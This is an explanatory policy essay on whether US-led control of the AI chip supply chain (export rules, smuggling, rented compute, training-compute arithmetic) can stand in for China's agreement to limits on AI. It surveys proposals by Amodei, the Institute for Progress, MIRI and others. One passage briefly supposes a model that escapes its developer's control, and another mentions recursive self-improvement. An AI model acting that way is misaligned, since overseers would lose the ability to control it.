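# Can control of the chip supply chain replace China's agreement to limits on AI?

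## What are chip chokepoints, and what does it mean to say they cannot replace consent?

Developers train and run advanced AI systems on specialised chips, often tens of thousands at a time, in large data centres. Making those chips takes machines and skills that only a few companies have, most of them in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. A chokepoint is a stage of production with so few suppliers that their governments can deny its products to other countries. Since October 2022 the United States has used several chokepoints to keep the best AI chips, and the tools for making them, away from China.

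Some proposals to limit advanced AI would also use the same chokepoints. These limits range from slowing the growth of AI capabilities to capping the size of training runs or halting them. If the countries that hold the chokepoints agreed on a limit, they could refuse chips to any country that didn't join, and the limit might then work without that country's agreement. We will call this the substitution view. China is the outsider that matters most, since its companies lead the field together with American ones. Critics say that denying China chips cannot replace its consent, but they mean at least three different things by this, and evidence that would settle one often wouldn't settle the others.

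### From design to data centre

The first stage in making an AI chip is design, which Nvidia, in California, dominates, ahead of AMD and the in-house teams at Google and Amazon. Nearly all designers depend on software from a few mostly American firms. Most designers own no factories, so they send the finished layout to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. For the leading AI chips, the foundry is usually TSMC in Taiwan.

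The foundry prints the layout onto a silicon wafer in layers. A lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, other tools etch the pattern and deposit new material, and the cycle repeats dozens of times. The finest layers require extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells machines that use it. A chipmaker without these machines can partly compensate by printing a single layer in several passes on older ones, but this takes more steps and produces more defective chips.

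The processor also needs very fast memory beside it, or it sits idle much of the time for lack of data. High-bandwidth memory provides this speed by stacking memory chips and wiring them together vertically. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of it. The foundry or a specialist packaging firm then mounts the processor and memory on a common base, and server makers build the result into data-centre machines.

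Some of these stages are easier to control than others. Extreme ultraviolet lithography has one supplier and high-bandwidth memory has three. Design is the hardest to control, because Huawei and other Chinese firms design their own AI chips. Restrictions also take effect at different speeds. Refusing to sell finished chips has an immediate effect, but leaves the buyer free to make substitutes. Refusing to sell chipmaking tools limits the buyer's ability to make those substitutes, though the full effect takes years because its existing factories keep running.

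### How a licence becomes a refusal

A government that wants to use a chokepoint needs legal power over the companies that form it. The United States exercises that power through export licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, keeps a list of controlled goods with technical thresholds. An exporter of a listed item needs a licence if the destination, the buyer or the intended use falls under a rule. BIS reviews applications under a stated policy of presuming approval, presuming denial or deciding case by case. A licence requirement with a presumption of denial has the same effect as a ban, and BIS can loosen it later by changing only the review policy.

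Most of the suppliers described above are foreign, and the US government regulates them through the foreign direct product rule. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that the rule gives BIS jurisdiction over foreign-made goods, even those with no American content, if they are the direct product of American technology, software or equipment. A chip that TSMC makes with American tools can therefore need an American licence. In December 2024 BIS also claimed jurisdiction over foreign chipmaking tools that contain even one US-origin chip, and told exporters to presume that all such tools contain one. The article interprets this as covering virtually every chipmaking tool in the world, though BIS exempted exports from countries with comparable controls, including Japan and the Netherlands.

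That exemption suggests that even a limit imposed without China's consent needs the consent of several other governments, a dependence the word "chokepoint" tends to hide. When the first controls appeared, Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* called them unilateral and judged that their long-term effect would depend largely on whether the EU, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a mid-2025 essay that attacks the whole approach, says Japan and the Netherlands joined unwillingly and still resist parts of the controls.

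### US controls on China, 2022 to 2026

The US rules of 7 October 2022 required licences to send China advanced AI chips, computers containing them and the tools for making advanced chips, but did not cover older generations of chips. One threshold was the speed of the links between chips, so Nvidia sold China versions with slower links. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), closed that gap by replacing link speed with performance density, roughly the processing power per unit of chip area. To catch resale, BIS also extended licensing to 43 countries, by the count in Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. A companion rule brought American controls on chipmaking tools closer to the Japanese and Dutch ones.

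In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools through *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). It also added 140 names to the Entity List, its register of organisations subject to special licence requirements. BIS issued two more rules in January 2025. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, would have set up worldwide licensing of advanced chips and controls on the trained parameters of some AI models. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out what foundries and packaging firms must check about the chips they make for others.

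After that, US policy became less consistent. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. In April 2025 it had barred sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip made to comply with the earlier rules, but it reversed the ban that summer. In September it extended Entity List restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, then suspended the change for a year from 10 November, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence and that orders were scarce, as reported in The Straits Times'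 *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

Throughout this period Chinese companies could also rent computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips while data centres there sold computing time to customers in China. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

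The rule that BIS filed on 16 November 2026 goes after this practice. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the centre will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. (The text says "super intelligence", or SI, where earlier rules said AI. The term is the administration's preferred name for the whole technology and does not imply abilities beyond the human.)

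The duty does not end with the first sale. If a data centre begins to serve such customers on that scale later, its owner or operator must get a licence, and those already doing so have 90 days to obtain one or "face future export restrictions". BIS will review applications case by case, and it exempts commercial recommender systems of the kind that shops and social media use. The same rule:

- requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk of diversion, with an exception for companies based in the United States that meet reporting conditions;
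- leaves foundries and packaging firms fewer ways to show that an advanced chip they have made for a designer falls outside the controls, if that designer is in a country that needs licences for AI chips;
- formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, at one site or across linked sites, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch.

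It is unclear how well the rule will hold up. Enforcement depends on what foreign data centres disclose about their customers, although Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that BIS will presume an exporter's knowledge if the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information. BIS says its 2023 rule already covered much of this renting, but Morrison Foerster call that claim contestable. WilmerHale point out that BIS had backed a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently on the premise that it lacked that authority.

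None of these rules limits AI in the way the proposals would. They restrict China but leave American developers free to train whatever they can afford. Under the substitution view, the countries running these controls would instead use them to enforce a limit on AI, and would have to keep to that limit themselves.

### Why a coverage percentage misleads

Whether someone outside a set of limits can carry out a training run depends on the uncovered compute, the absolute amount of computing power that the limits don't reach. Supporters of chokepoints often talk instead about coverage, the share of the world's relevant chips or computing power that the limits do reach. Coverage of 95% sounds nearly complete, but the percentage alone doesn't show how much compute is left over.

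Take a cap on training runs, in FLOP (single arithmetic operations, whose total measures the size of a run). The cap fails when

uncovered chips × speed per chip × utilisation × running time ≥ the forbidden level.

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's top speed that a real training run achieves. Dividing the BIS threshold of 12 million units by 750 chips gives 16,000 units per chip, which at 16 bits is a top speed of about 10^15 operations per second for one H100. At 40% utilisation, one H100 delivers about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year.

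Suppose, for illustration, that the world holds the equivalent of 20 million H100s and that a treaty caps training runs at 10^27 FLOP. Coverage of 95% would leave out the equivalent of a million H100s, which together would reach the cap in about 29 days. If their owners could link only a tenth of them for a single run, it would take about 290 days, so they could still exceed the cap within a year.

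If the cap in the same world is instead 10^29 FLOP and coverage drops to 80%, four million chips are uncovered. Even if all of them worked on the same run, they would need almost two years to reach the cap. Coverage of 80% is therefore enough for a cap meant to hold for a year.

Covering the same percentage of chips also leaves more of them outside as the world's stock grows. At 95% coverage, 50,000 chips are left out of a stock of one million, and a million are left out of a stock of 20 million. Developers also keep finding ways to reach a given ability with fewer operations, so a cap that is not lowered permits more capable AI every year.

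The November rule extends controls to chips rented in third countries, which reduces the compute available to Chinese developers, but it does not affect chips inside China. It also deliberately exempts data centres below a threshold. A data centre just under that threshold could give Chinese customers roughly 10^25 FLOP over a year, about the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Several unlinked centres could each provide that much, although combining them in one training run would be hard.

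The formula applies best to caps on training. A complete halt sets the limit so low that even a modest amount of compute outside the controls is enough to break it. A rule about how people use AI, such as one that allows only narrow tools, has to cover running models as well as training them, and running an existing model takes far less compute than training one.

### Degrees of consent

Consent, a state's agreement to be bound, comes in degrees. A government can attend talks without promising anything, sign a declaration of shared aims, or accept a limit precise enough that others can tell what would break it. It can go further and let outsiders check, by agreed means, whether it complies with that limit.

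Accounts of the meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 illustrate the difference between consenting to a specific limit and sharing an aim. By Bessent's account in The Straits Times, the two agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved, which would be consent to a specific limit on one use of AI. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times (2026), drawing on the Xinhua news agency, reported that Xi called for both countries to coordinate on safety risks and keep AI under human control, which is closer to a shared aim. Neither account describes any inspection.

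In the formula, consent can move chips from the uncovered side to the covered side. Talks and declarations move none. If China accepts a specific cap and keeps its word, its chips become covered, and accepting inspection lets others check whether it is complying. The claim that chokepoints cannot replace consent is therefore rather weak if consent means signing a declaration. It is much stronger if consent means accepting inspection, because a seller can't find out what a buyer does with the chips it already owns by refusing to sell it more.

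### Three readings of the claim

On the first reading, no limit can work without China. The Cairo Review comes close to this when it argues that without the Chinese government and companies "no globally acceptable set of guardrails can be established". That wording is nearly true by definition, since guardrails that China rejects are not globally acceptable. The substitution view concerns a separate question, which is whether such guardrails could still be effective. Because the first reading covers every limit, a single counterexample would refute it. The counterexample would be a worthwhile limit that forbids a level of AI that all the compute outside the limit could not reach. Evidence that China's existing chips already exceed any level worth forbidding would support the first reading, as would evidence that dangerous abilities need so little computing that chip denial hardly matters.

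A second group of critics accepts that denial works for a while but argues that chokepoints only delay China. Whether they are right depends on how fast China's own chip output grows, how many chips smugglers bring in, and how quickly the computing needed for a given ability falls. If uncovered compute climbs towards the forbidden level year after year, they are right, and the useful question becomes how many years remain and what governments could do with them. They are wrong if it stalls because Chinese factories cannot get past the missing tools and old chips wear out faster than new ones arrive. They would also be wrong if uncovered compute had already passed that level before the limit began, since denial would then have caused no delay.

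The third reading accepts most of the substitution view but holds that chokepoints, even when they work, do more harm and carry more risk than an agreement would. The Cairo Review provides much of the case, citing disruption costing the chip industry hundreds of billions of dollars, retaliatory Chinese restrictions on rare earths, and the danger that Beijing would act against Taiwan if it believed American firms were close to a decisive lead. The essay gives no method for the cost figure, and the Taiwan scenario is a conjecture about how Chinese leaders would reason, so neither is strong evidence alone. Evidence that the controls had led to retaliation or military planning would strengthen this reading. It would be weaker if denying China chips had made it more willing to bargain, or if there were signs that an agreement would itself do serious harm because inspection proved intrusive or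 cheating went unnoticed. Chokepoints have to be compared with an agreement China would plausibly accept and keep, and the harms of such an agreement are much harder to estimate than those of controls already in force.

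## How are limits supposed to work without China's agreement?

A common objection to slowing AI development in the United States is that China would keep going and overtake the United States. President Trump said in September 2026 that calls for a slowdown could let China eclipse the country, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The substitution view is partly a reply to this objection. The idea is that if the countries that control the chokepoints deny China chips, Chinese developers will fall further behind, and American developers will gain months to slow down and make their systems safer without losing their lead. China doesn't have to agree to anything, so long as it stays too far behind for its own systems to matter.

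Hardly anyone defends all of this. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* comes closest. It concludes that slowing down would shrink the American lead less than people assume, so the United States may be able to regulate without an agreement with China. Other supporters of chip denial defend some of the steps and also hope for Chinese cooperation.

### Denying chips and widening the lead

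The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimates that the United States has a 50- to 100-fold advantage over China in producing AI computing power. The advantage is only about tenfold in the computing power that developers can use, because China still gets chips from outside. Chinese companies buy some under licence and smuggle others. Foundries may also be making chips for front companies for Chinese buyers, and Chinese developers rent computing power abroad. The White House says that Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on rented Nvidia chips in Thailand. The BIS rule of November 2026 tightens the controls on foundries and rentals but does not restrict licensed sales any further.

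The Institute wants Congress to close the gaps with three bills. The MATCH Act would bar immersion lithography machines, the best tools for printing chips after extreme ultraviolet machines, from all of China. The AI OVERWATCH Act would write the restrictions on the most advanced chips into law, and the Chip Security Act would require a way to check where chips are. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that all three have the backing of Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models.

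Chip denial alone would leave Chinese developers another way to keep up. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's outputs, copying some of its abilities with far less computing. The Institute for Progress therefore wants American companies to share information about such copying and to guard their models' trained parameters against theft. It also expects chip controls to make distillation less effective, since a small model learns less from a large one than a bigger model would.

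The Institute starts from a lead of about eight months. Tighter chip controls could raise the tenfold advantage to well over a hundredfold, which it thinks would add "several months". Ending distillation would add about seven more, by an industry estimate. The Institute says the lead might exceed two years in the best case. That looks optimistic, because the starting eight months and the seven from ending distillation total 15, so chip controls would have to add at least nine more.

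In *2028* (2026), a policy paper with two scenarios for that year, Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months from much the same measures. But the paper cites a study in which tighter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times China's computing power, far less than a hundredfold. The two ratios may be based on different stocks of chips, but a difference this large still suggests that nobody can predict the effect of tighter controls very well. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in holding back its Chinese competitors.

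There is also reason to expect diminishing returns from denying China chips, because each further step in ability takes a multiple of the computing power that the last one took. ChinaTalk reports the Institute's estimate that the top American labs have about 16 times the computing power of the Chinese ones, which on past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over three months. Halving China's computing power would therefore gain the United States only about three months. An American lab could also give up half of its own computing power and lose no more than that, which is the less obvious part of the case for acting alone.

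### Spending the lead on safety

A lead does nothing for safety if developers use it only to get further ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes using it for "pacing", in which companies would keep training models, but slowly enough to make each one safe and let outside evaluators confirm it. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that researchers can learn something from current models. If slowing down gave researchers an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities, he argues, they could greatly reduce the risk by working on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend.

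The Institute for Progress proposes a narrower version, with thresholds for the riskiest uses of AI to automate AI research. Once a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and chips into safety research or into putting existing models to use. Under this plan, AI progress might still be much faster than it is today.

A lead over China could make it easier for the United States to limit AI. Anthropic argues that when American and Chinese labs are close, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. This is plausible, but it shows only that a leader could slow down, not that it would. Even if the United States were two years ahead of China, an American company might be only a few weeks ahead of another American company, and that rivalry would push it just as hard.

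Without China's agreement, the plan requires domestic rules. Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to agree on common standards and limits to the rate of progress, though he admits that some of this is legally difficult without government support. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators working inside the companies. The legislation would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, and pace frontier AI development more broadly. The plan therefore depends on considerable support from the US government, and Trump had dismissed the calls for a slowdown as part of a "SICK conspiracy".

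### How long a lead lasts

Suppose the leader stops completely. It is L months ahead, counted in months of progress at the usual frontier pace, and its rival advances at a fraction r of that pace. The rival catches up after

L ÷ r months.

A leader that is eight months ahead can stop for eight months before a rival at full pace catches up. If the rival moves at half pace, the leader can stop for 16 months, and at a quarter of the pace, for 32. If the rival's pace, r, changes over time, the rival catches up once its total progress equals the lead of L months. The table applies this to two leads and some invented values of r.

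| Rival's pace (r) | Catches an 8-month lead after | Catches a 24-month lead after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 throughout | 8 months | 24 months |
| 0.5 throughout | 16 months | 48 months |
| 0.25 throughout | 32 months | 96 months |
| 0.5 at first, rising by 0.5 a year | 11 months | 24 months |
| 0.5 at first, halving every year | 45 months | never |

A rival that stays the same distance behind a moving leader is advancing as fast as the leader, so its r is 1. The case for acting alone depends on r dropping once the leader stops, and there is some reason to think it would. ChinaTalk compares Chinese labs to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream. They distil American models, buy training data cheaply once it is a few months old, and adopt techniques that American labs have already paid to test. The article estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind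 if it could not do these things. The evidence for the size of this effect is thin, and much of it comes from a few published distillation experiments.

If the estimate is roughly right, the rival could nearly match a leader that had stopped by copying its last models. Passing the leader would take longer, because the rival would have to make further progress on its own with fewer chips. The same reasoning applies if American companies keep training but hold new models back for six extra months of testing. Chinese labs would have to wait six months longer to copy those models, so the gap might hardly change. The delay would allow more time for tests, but it would not slow AI progress inside the companies.

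But r could also rise. Chinese factories might make more chips, or Chinese labs might use AI to speed up their own research. A pause might itself persuade Beijing to race to take the lead. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a mathematical model of a two-player race, by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which one possible outcome is that the leader pauses while the laggard sprints. In the table, a 24-month lead lasts half as long if a half-speed rival speeds up every year. If the rival slows down instead, its total progress never reaches nine months' worth, so a nine-month lead would last for good. Nobody knows whether r would rise or fall, but it depends heavily on how many chips China can obtain or make.

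A leader that slows down can keep its lead much longer than one that stops. Suppose the leader is L months ahead at its usual pace, and the rival moves at a fraction r of that pace. If the leader slows to a fraction s, the rival needs L ÷ (r − s) months to catch up, and if s is at least as large as r, it never does. Against a half-speed rival, an eight-month lead lasts 16 months if the leader stops and 32 if it continues at a quarter of its usual pace. At half pace, the leader keeps its full lead indefinitely. This is a reason to slow down rather than stop. Amodei also favours slowing down, and calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

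All of this assumes that the leader can use up its whole lead, which Amodei doesn't want. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he insists a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake, and NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* quotes him as wanting democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible". If the leader must keep six months of an eight-month lead, it can use only two, which allows a four-month stop against a rival moving at half speed. A two-year stop would use up a full year of lead. The New Indian Express complains that Amodei asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The two aims are compatible if denial widens the lead first, or if it slows China more than pacing slows the Americans, but both conditions are hard to meet.

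A rival that stays behind may still be dangerous. Military advantage is relative, so keeping a rival behind helps against a military threat. But a model that can help someone make a pathogen, or that escapes its developer's control, is dangerous however far ahead the leader is, so a lag only postpones the danger. Supporters of denial can reply that the leader would use the delay to prepare. The Institute for Progress expected that by the end of 2026 Chinese organisations would be able to run a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which is unusually good at finding flaws in software. It thought this left about four months to strengthen American defences. The reply is fairly strong for software, where the better model can find the flaws first and programmers can repair them. It is weaker for biology, where the Institute itself thinks attackers have a large advantage and defences depend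 on slow physical work such as manufacturing.

### Deterrence in place of denial

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a limit on AI that would not require a treaty or a technological lead. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

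*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the threat of sabotage could deter a state from trying to build an AI system that would let it dominate the others. Its rivals would be in danger whether it kept control of the system or lost it, so they would have good reason to stop the project. They could begin by spying on it and covertly spoiling its training runs. If that failed, they could attack the data centre's computers or power supply, and in the extreme case bomb it. The paper does support controls on chips, but mainly to keep them from terrorists and rogue states.

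For the threat to work, each side has to see roughly what the other is building, be able to damage it, and know which step would provoke an attack. All three conditions are doubtful for AI. Progress inside a data centre is hard to observe, a developer can spread its work over many sites or put it underground, and the two governments have never agreed which step would provoke an attack. A mistaken attack could also start a war.

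China could also use this threat against an American project, and a two-year lead over every rival might provoke it to do so. Deterrence may therefore restrain China without its consent, but it also gives China a way to restrain the United States, and it fits badly with a strategy that relies on building a large lead.

### What each author wants from China

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Amodei, comes closest to arguing that control of the chip supply chain can replace China's agreement. He proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking tools among its members and deny them to everyone else. The benefits of joining and the disadvantages of staying out would both grow over time. Ideally the whole world would join, but he intends the coalition to be worthwhile even if some governments never do. Its members could then "contain and outcompete" the regimes outside,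 but this would not necessarily make those regimes keep to a limit.

The last step in the pacing essays is coordination with China's government. KPBS quotes Amodei as writing that global pacing "will require cooperation with China". Beijing called the essay's warnings about China fearmongering. The New Indian Express reports that Amodei sets out four levels of agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause. The third is a speed limit on self-improvement, which he compares to the American-Soviet agreements that capped missile numbers. Nobody can yet measure from outside how fast AI is improving itself, the way satellites could count missiles, so China would have to accept inspection as well as the limit.

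Amodei thinks democracies can use a lead to pace their own AI development without China, but he doesn't think they can pace the world that way, so his position is less contradictory than it seems. On global limits, he is close to the critics who say nothing works without China. Until there is an agreement, he treats denial as a way to gain time. He rejects the argument that denial does more harm than an agreement would, since he wants the United States to both negotiate and keep its export controls.

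In its paper on 2028, Anthropic asks still less of China, proposing only dialogue with Chinese experts on safety, which it expects to go best when the American lead is large. But the company has also written, in a passage quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, that a meaningful pause would need well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to verify that the others had stopped. In Anthropic's view, then, a pause needs China's agreement, although the United States can build a lead without it.

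The Institute for Progress fits best with those who think that denial only delays. It says that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability may fall at least tenfold each year. At that rate, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's computing power would need about two years to match what the leader can train today. The Institute expects dangerous abilities to spread widely eventually. It recommends that the American and Chinese governments use their talks to write common guidelines for automated AI research and to discuss how each could check on the other. It also wants American intelligence agencies to track large data centres abroad, rather than rely on Chinese openness alone.

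ChinaTalk rejects outright the idea that no limit on AI can work without China's agreement. The limits it discusses are modest and apply only to American labs. They would restrict the labs' computing power or their use of AI in research, and require longer testing before release. The article predicts that such restrictions would use up only part of the American lead. This does not show that the United States could enforce a worldwide halt alone.

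The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, wants a worldwide halt. Its 2025 draft agreement would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP and other research that leads towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. At the rate worked out earlier for one H100, about 80 of these chips could reach that total in a year, so no embargo could keep China below it. The team therefore wants the United States and China to lead the coalition together, with inspections in both countries. Members would use chokepoints only against countries that refuse to join, denying them chips and chipmaking tools, and could resort to sabotage or force to stop forbidden work. The team thus accepts something like the substitution view for smaller countries outside the agreement, but not for China. It concedes that the agreement would give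 up the American lead, but considers this worthwhile because it thinks a race is more dangerous. In this it sides with the critics who prefer an agreement to denial even where denial works.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, would stop at a higher level. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he proposes to confine AI to tools by ruling out systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would cap training at 10^27 FLOP and the running of a single model at 10^20 operations per second, partly through security features built into the chips. Reaching the training cap within a year takes about 80,000 H100s, so denying chips to an outsider has a better chance of keeping it below that cap. Denying chips would do little to enforce the rest of the proposal inside China, since a company with a capable model can turn it into an autonomous agent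 with few extra chips. Aguirre relies on self-interest to enforce that part. If nobody can control such a system, neither government gains by building it first, and each has its own reason to forbid it at home. Beijing would still be consenting, but for its own safety and not in exchange for chips.

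## How much could China do with the chips it already has?

An export ban stops future deliveries, but the buyer keeps the chips it already has. In October 2023 the United States banned sales of the H800, which Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips. By then Chinese customers had bought about 116,000, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s and released it in December 2024, more than a year after the ban. DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had begun buying chips years earlier. It spent roughly $180 million on two data centres when only four other Chinese companies had as many chips, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*.

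The simplest argument against substituting chip controls for China's agreement is that Chinese developers could keep using the chips they already have, even if the countries that control the chokepoints agreed on a limit and denied China any more chips. How much this matters depends on how many chips they have, how many could work on a single training run, and how the chips age.

### Where the chips came from

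Researchers count China's stock of chips in H100-equivalents, which rate each chip by its peak speed relative to Nvidia's H100. ChinaTalk's count, published in April 2026, adds up four sources.

| Source | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled into China | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
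| Bought from Chinese chip companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rented in data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

China's total, including rented chips, was about 2.8 million, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That is about 14% of the roughly 20 million that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide. Without the rented chips, China had about 1.8 million, or 9%.

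The count of legal purchases is the most reliable, since Nvidia and AMD report their sales. China bought nearly 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, but they add only about 224,000 H100-equivalents because their arithmetic is slow. H20s have plenty of fast memory, though, and ChinaTalk thinks they may be better than H100s for running models for users. A single total in H100-equivalents is therefore a better measure of China's capacity to train models than of its capacity to run them.

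A companion article, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, also arrived at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, by estimating how much computing Chinese AI services and training runs need. Those workloads account for only 558,000 H100-equivalents, and the article gets to 2.8 million by assuming that a fifth of the fleet is working at any moment. The match is only limited support for the figure because the total depends heavily on that assumption. It would be 5.6 million if the share were 10%, and 1.9 million if it were 30%.

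Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing power, provides better support. It estimates from customs data that about 10% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips China makes itself, and 72% in the United States (summarised in its *Geopolitics of AI*). The Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that this method works because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. China has about 18% of the chips by number, but many are slower models. Counts of visible data centres give lower figures for China, which the Federal Reserve (2026) treats as lower bounds because outsiders can verify only some of the systems.

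China's stock has probably grown a good deal since the April count. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from November 2026, estimates that Chinese companies rent about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, roughly a fifth of their supply, which implies a total of around six million. ChinaTalk calls its numbers illustrative, and some of the increase may come from the new model it has built since April.

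### Smuggled chips

Estimates of smuggling vary the most, because smugglers hide their sales. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the quantity in two ways. On the export side, it adds up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing or were diverted, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. On the Chinese side, it multiplies the number of black-market sellers by the volume each one handles. The combined median is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

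Most of this range comes from uncertainty about what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI allows for anything from 10% to 80%. ChinaTalk raised its estimate for 2025 from 240,000 chips to 312,000 after one news story about executives of the server maker Supermicro. CNAS, a think tank in Washington, gave a median estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range from about 10,000 to several hundred thousand (CNAS 2025).

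Trade records suggest that many chips are being smuggled into China. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said there is no evidence of diversion, but Quartz reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, contradicted him.

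Epoch AI notes that the median estimate, 660,000 H100-equivalents, is comparable to what xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had at the end of 2025. Smuggling alone may therefore have given China as much computing power as a leading American AI developer, although many different owners hold the chips and can't call on Nvidia for repairs.

### Rented chips

It is too late to deny China the chips already installed there, but a data centre's owner can still switch off chips that Chinese customers rent abroad. A government with authority over the data centre, in Malaysia for example, can also cut those customers off. The American remote-access rule of November 2026 tries to do this through licences.

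Before that rule, renting was an ordinary business. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese provider, and contracts in South-East Asia that run for five to seven years. The total is uncertain because cloud companies don't publish it. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates it at between 670,000 and nine million H100-equivalents. The upper figure includes every chip available for commercial rent worldwide, so it is only a ceiling, and King thinks the true total is probably near the lower figure.

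Chinese labs now seem able to use rented chips for large training runs, though ChinaTalk doubted this in April because of the delay in sending data over long distances. A run that takes place entirely inside one Malaysian data centre needs no fast link to China. In November ChinaTalk counted rentals as a third of the computing power that Chinese labs could use for their most advanced models. It also cited an analysis in which Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs that six leading Chinese models were trained on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Chinese labs can get those chips only by renting or smuggling them.

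ChinaTalk estimates that each additional tenth of China's rented chips that the United States actually cuts off would delay the growth of China's frontier computing power by a little over a month by the end of 2028. But China would still have the chips inside its borders, which the rest of the calculation covers.

### One large training run

Suppose China commits 100,000 H100-equivalents to one run, each with a top speed of 10^15 operations per second, and achieves 40% utilisation. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the run uses

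100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

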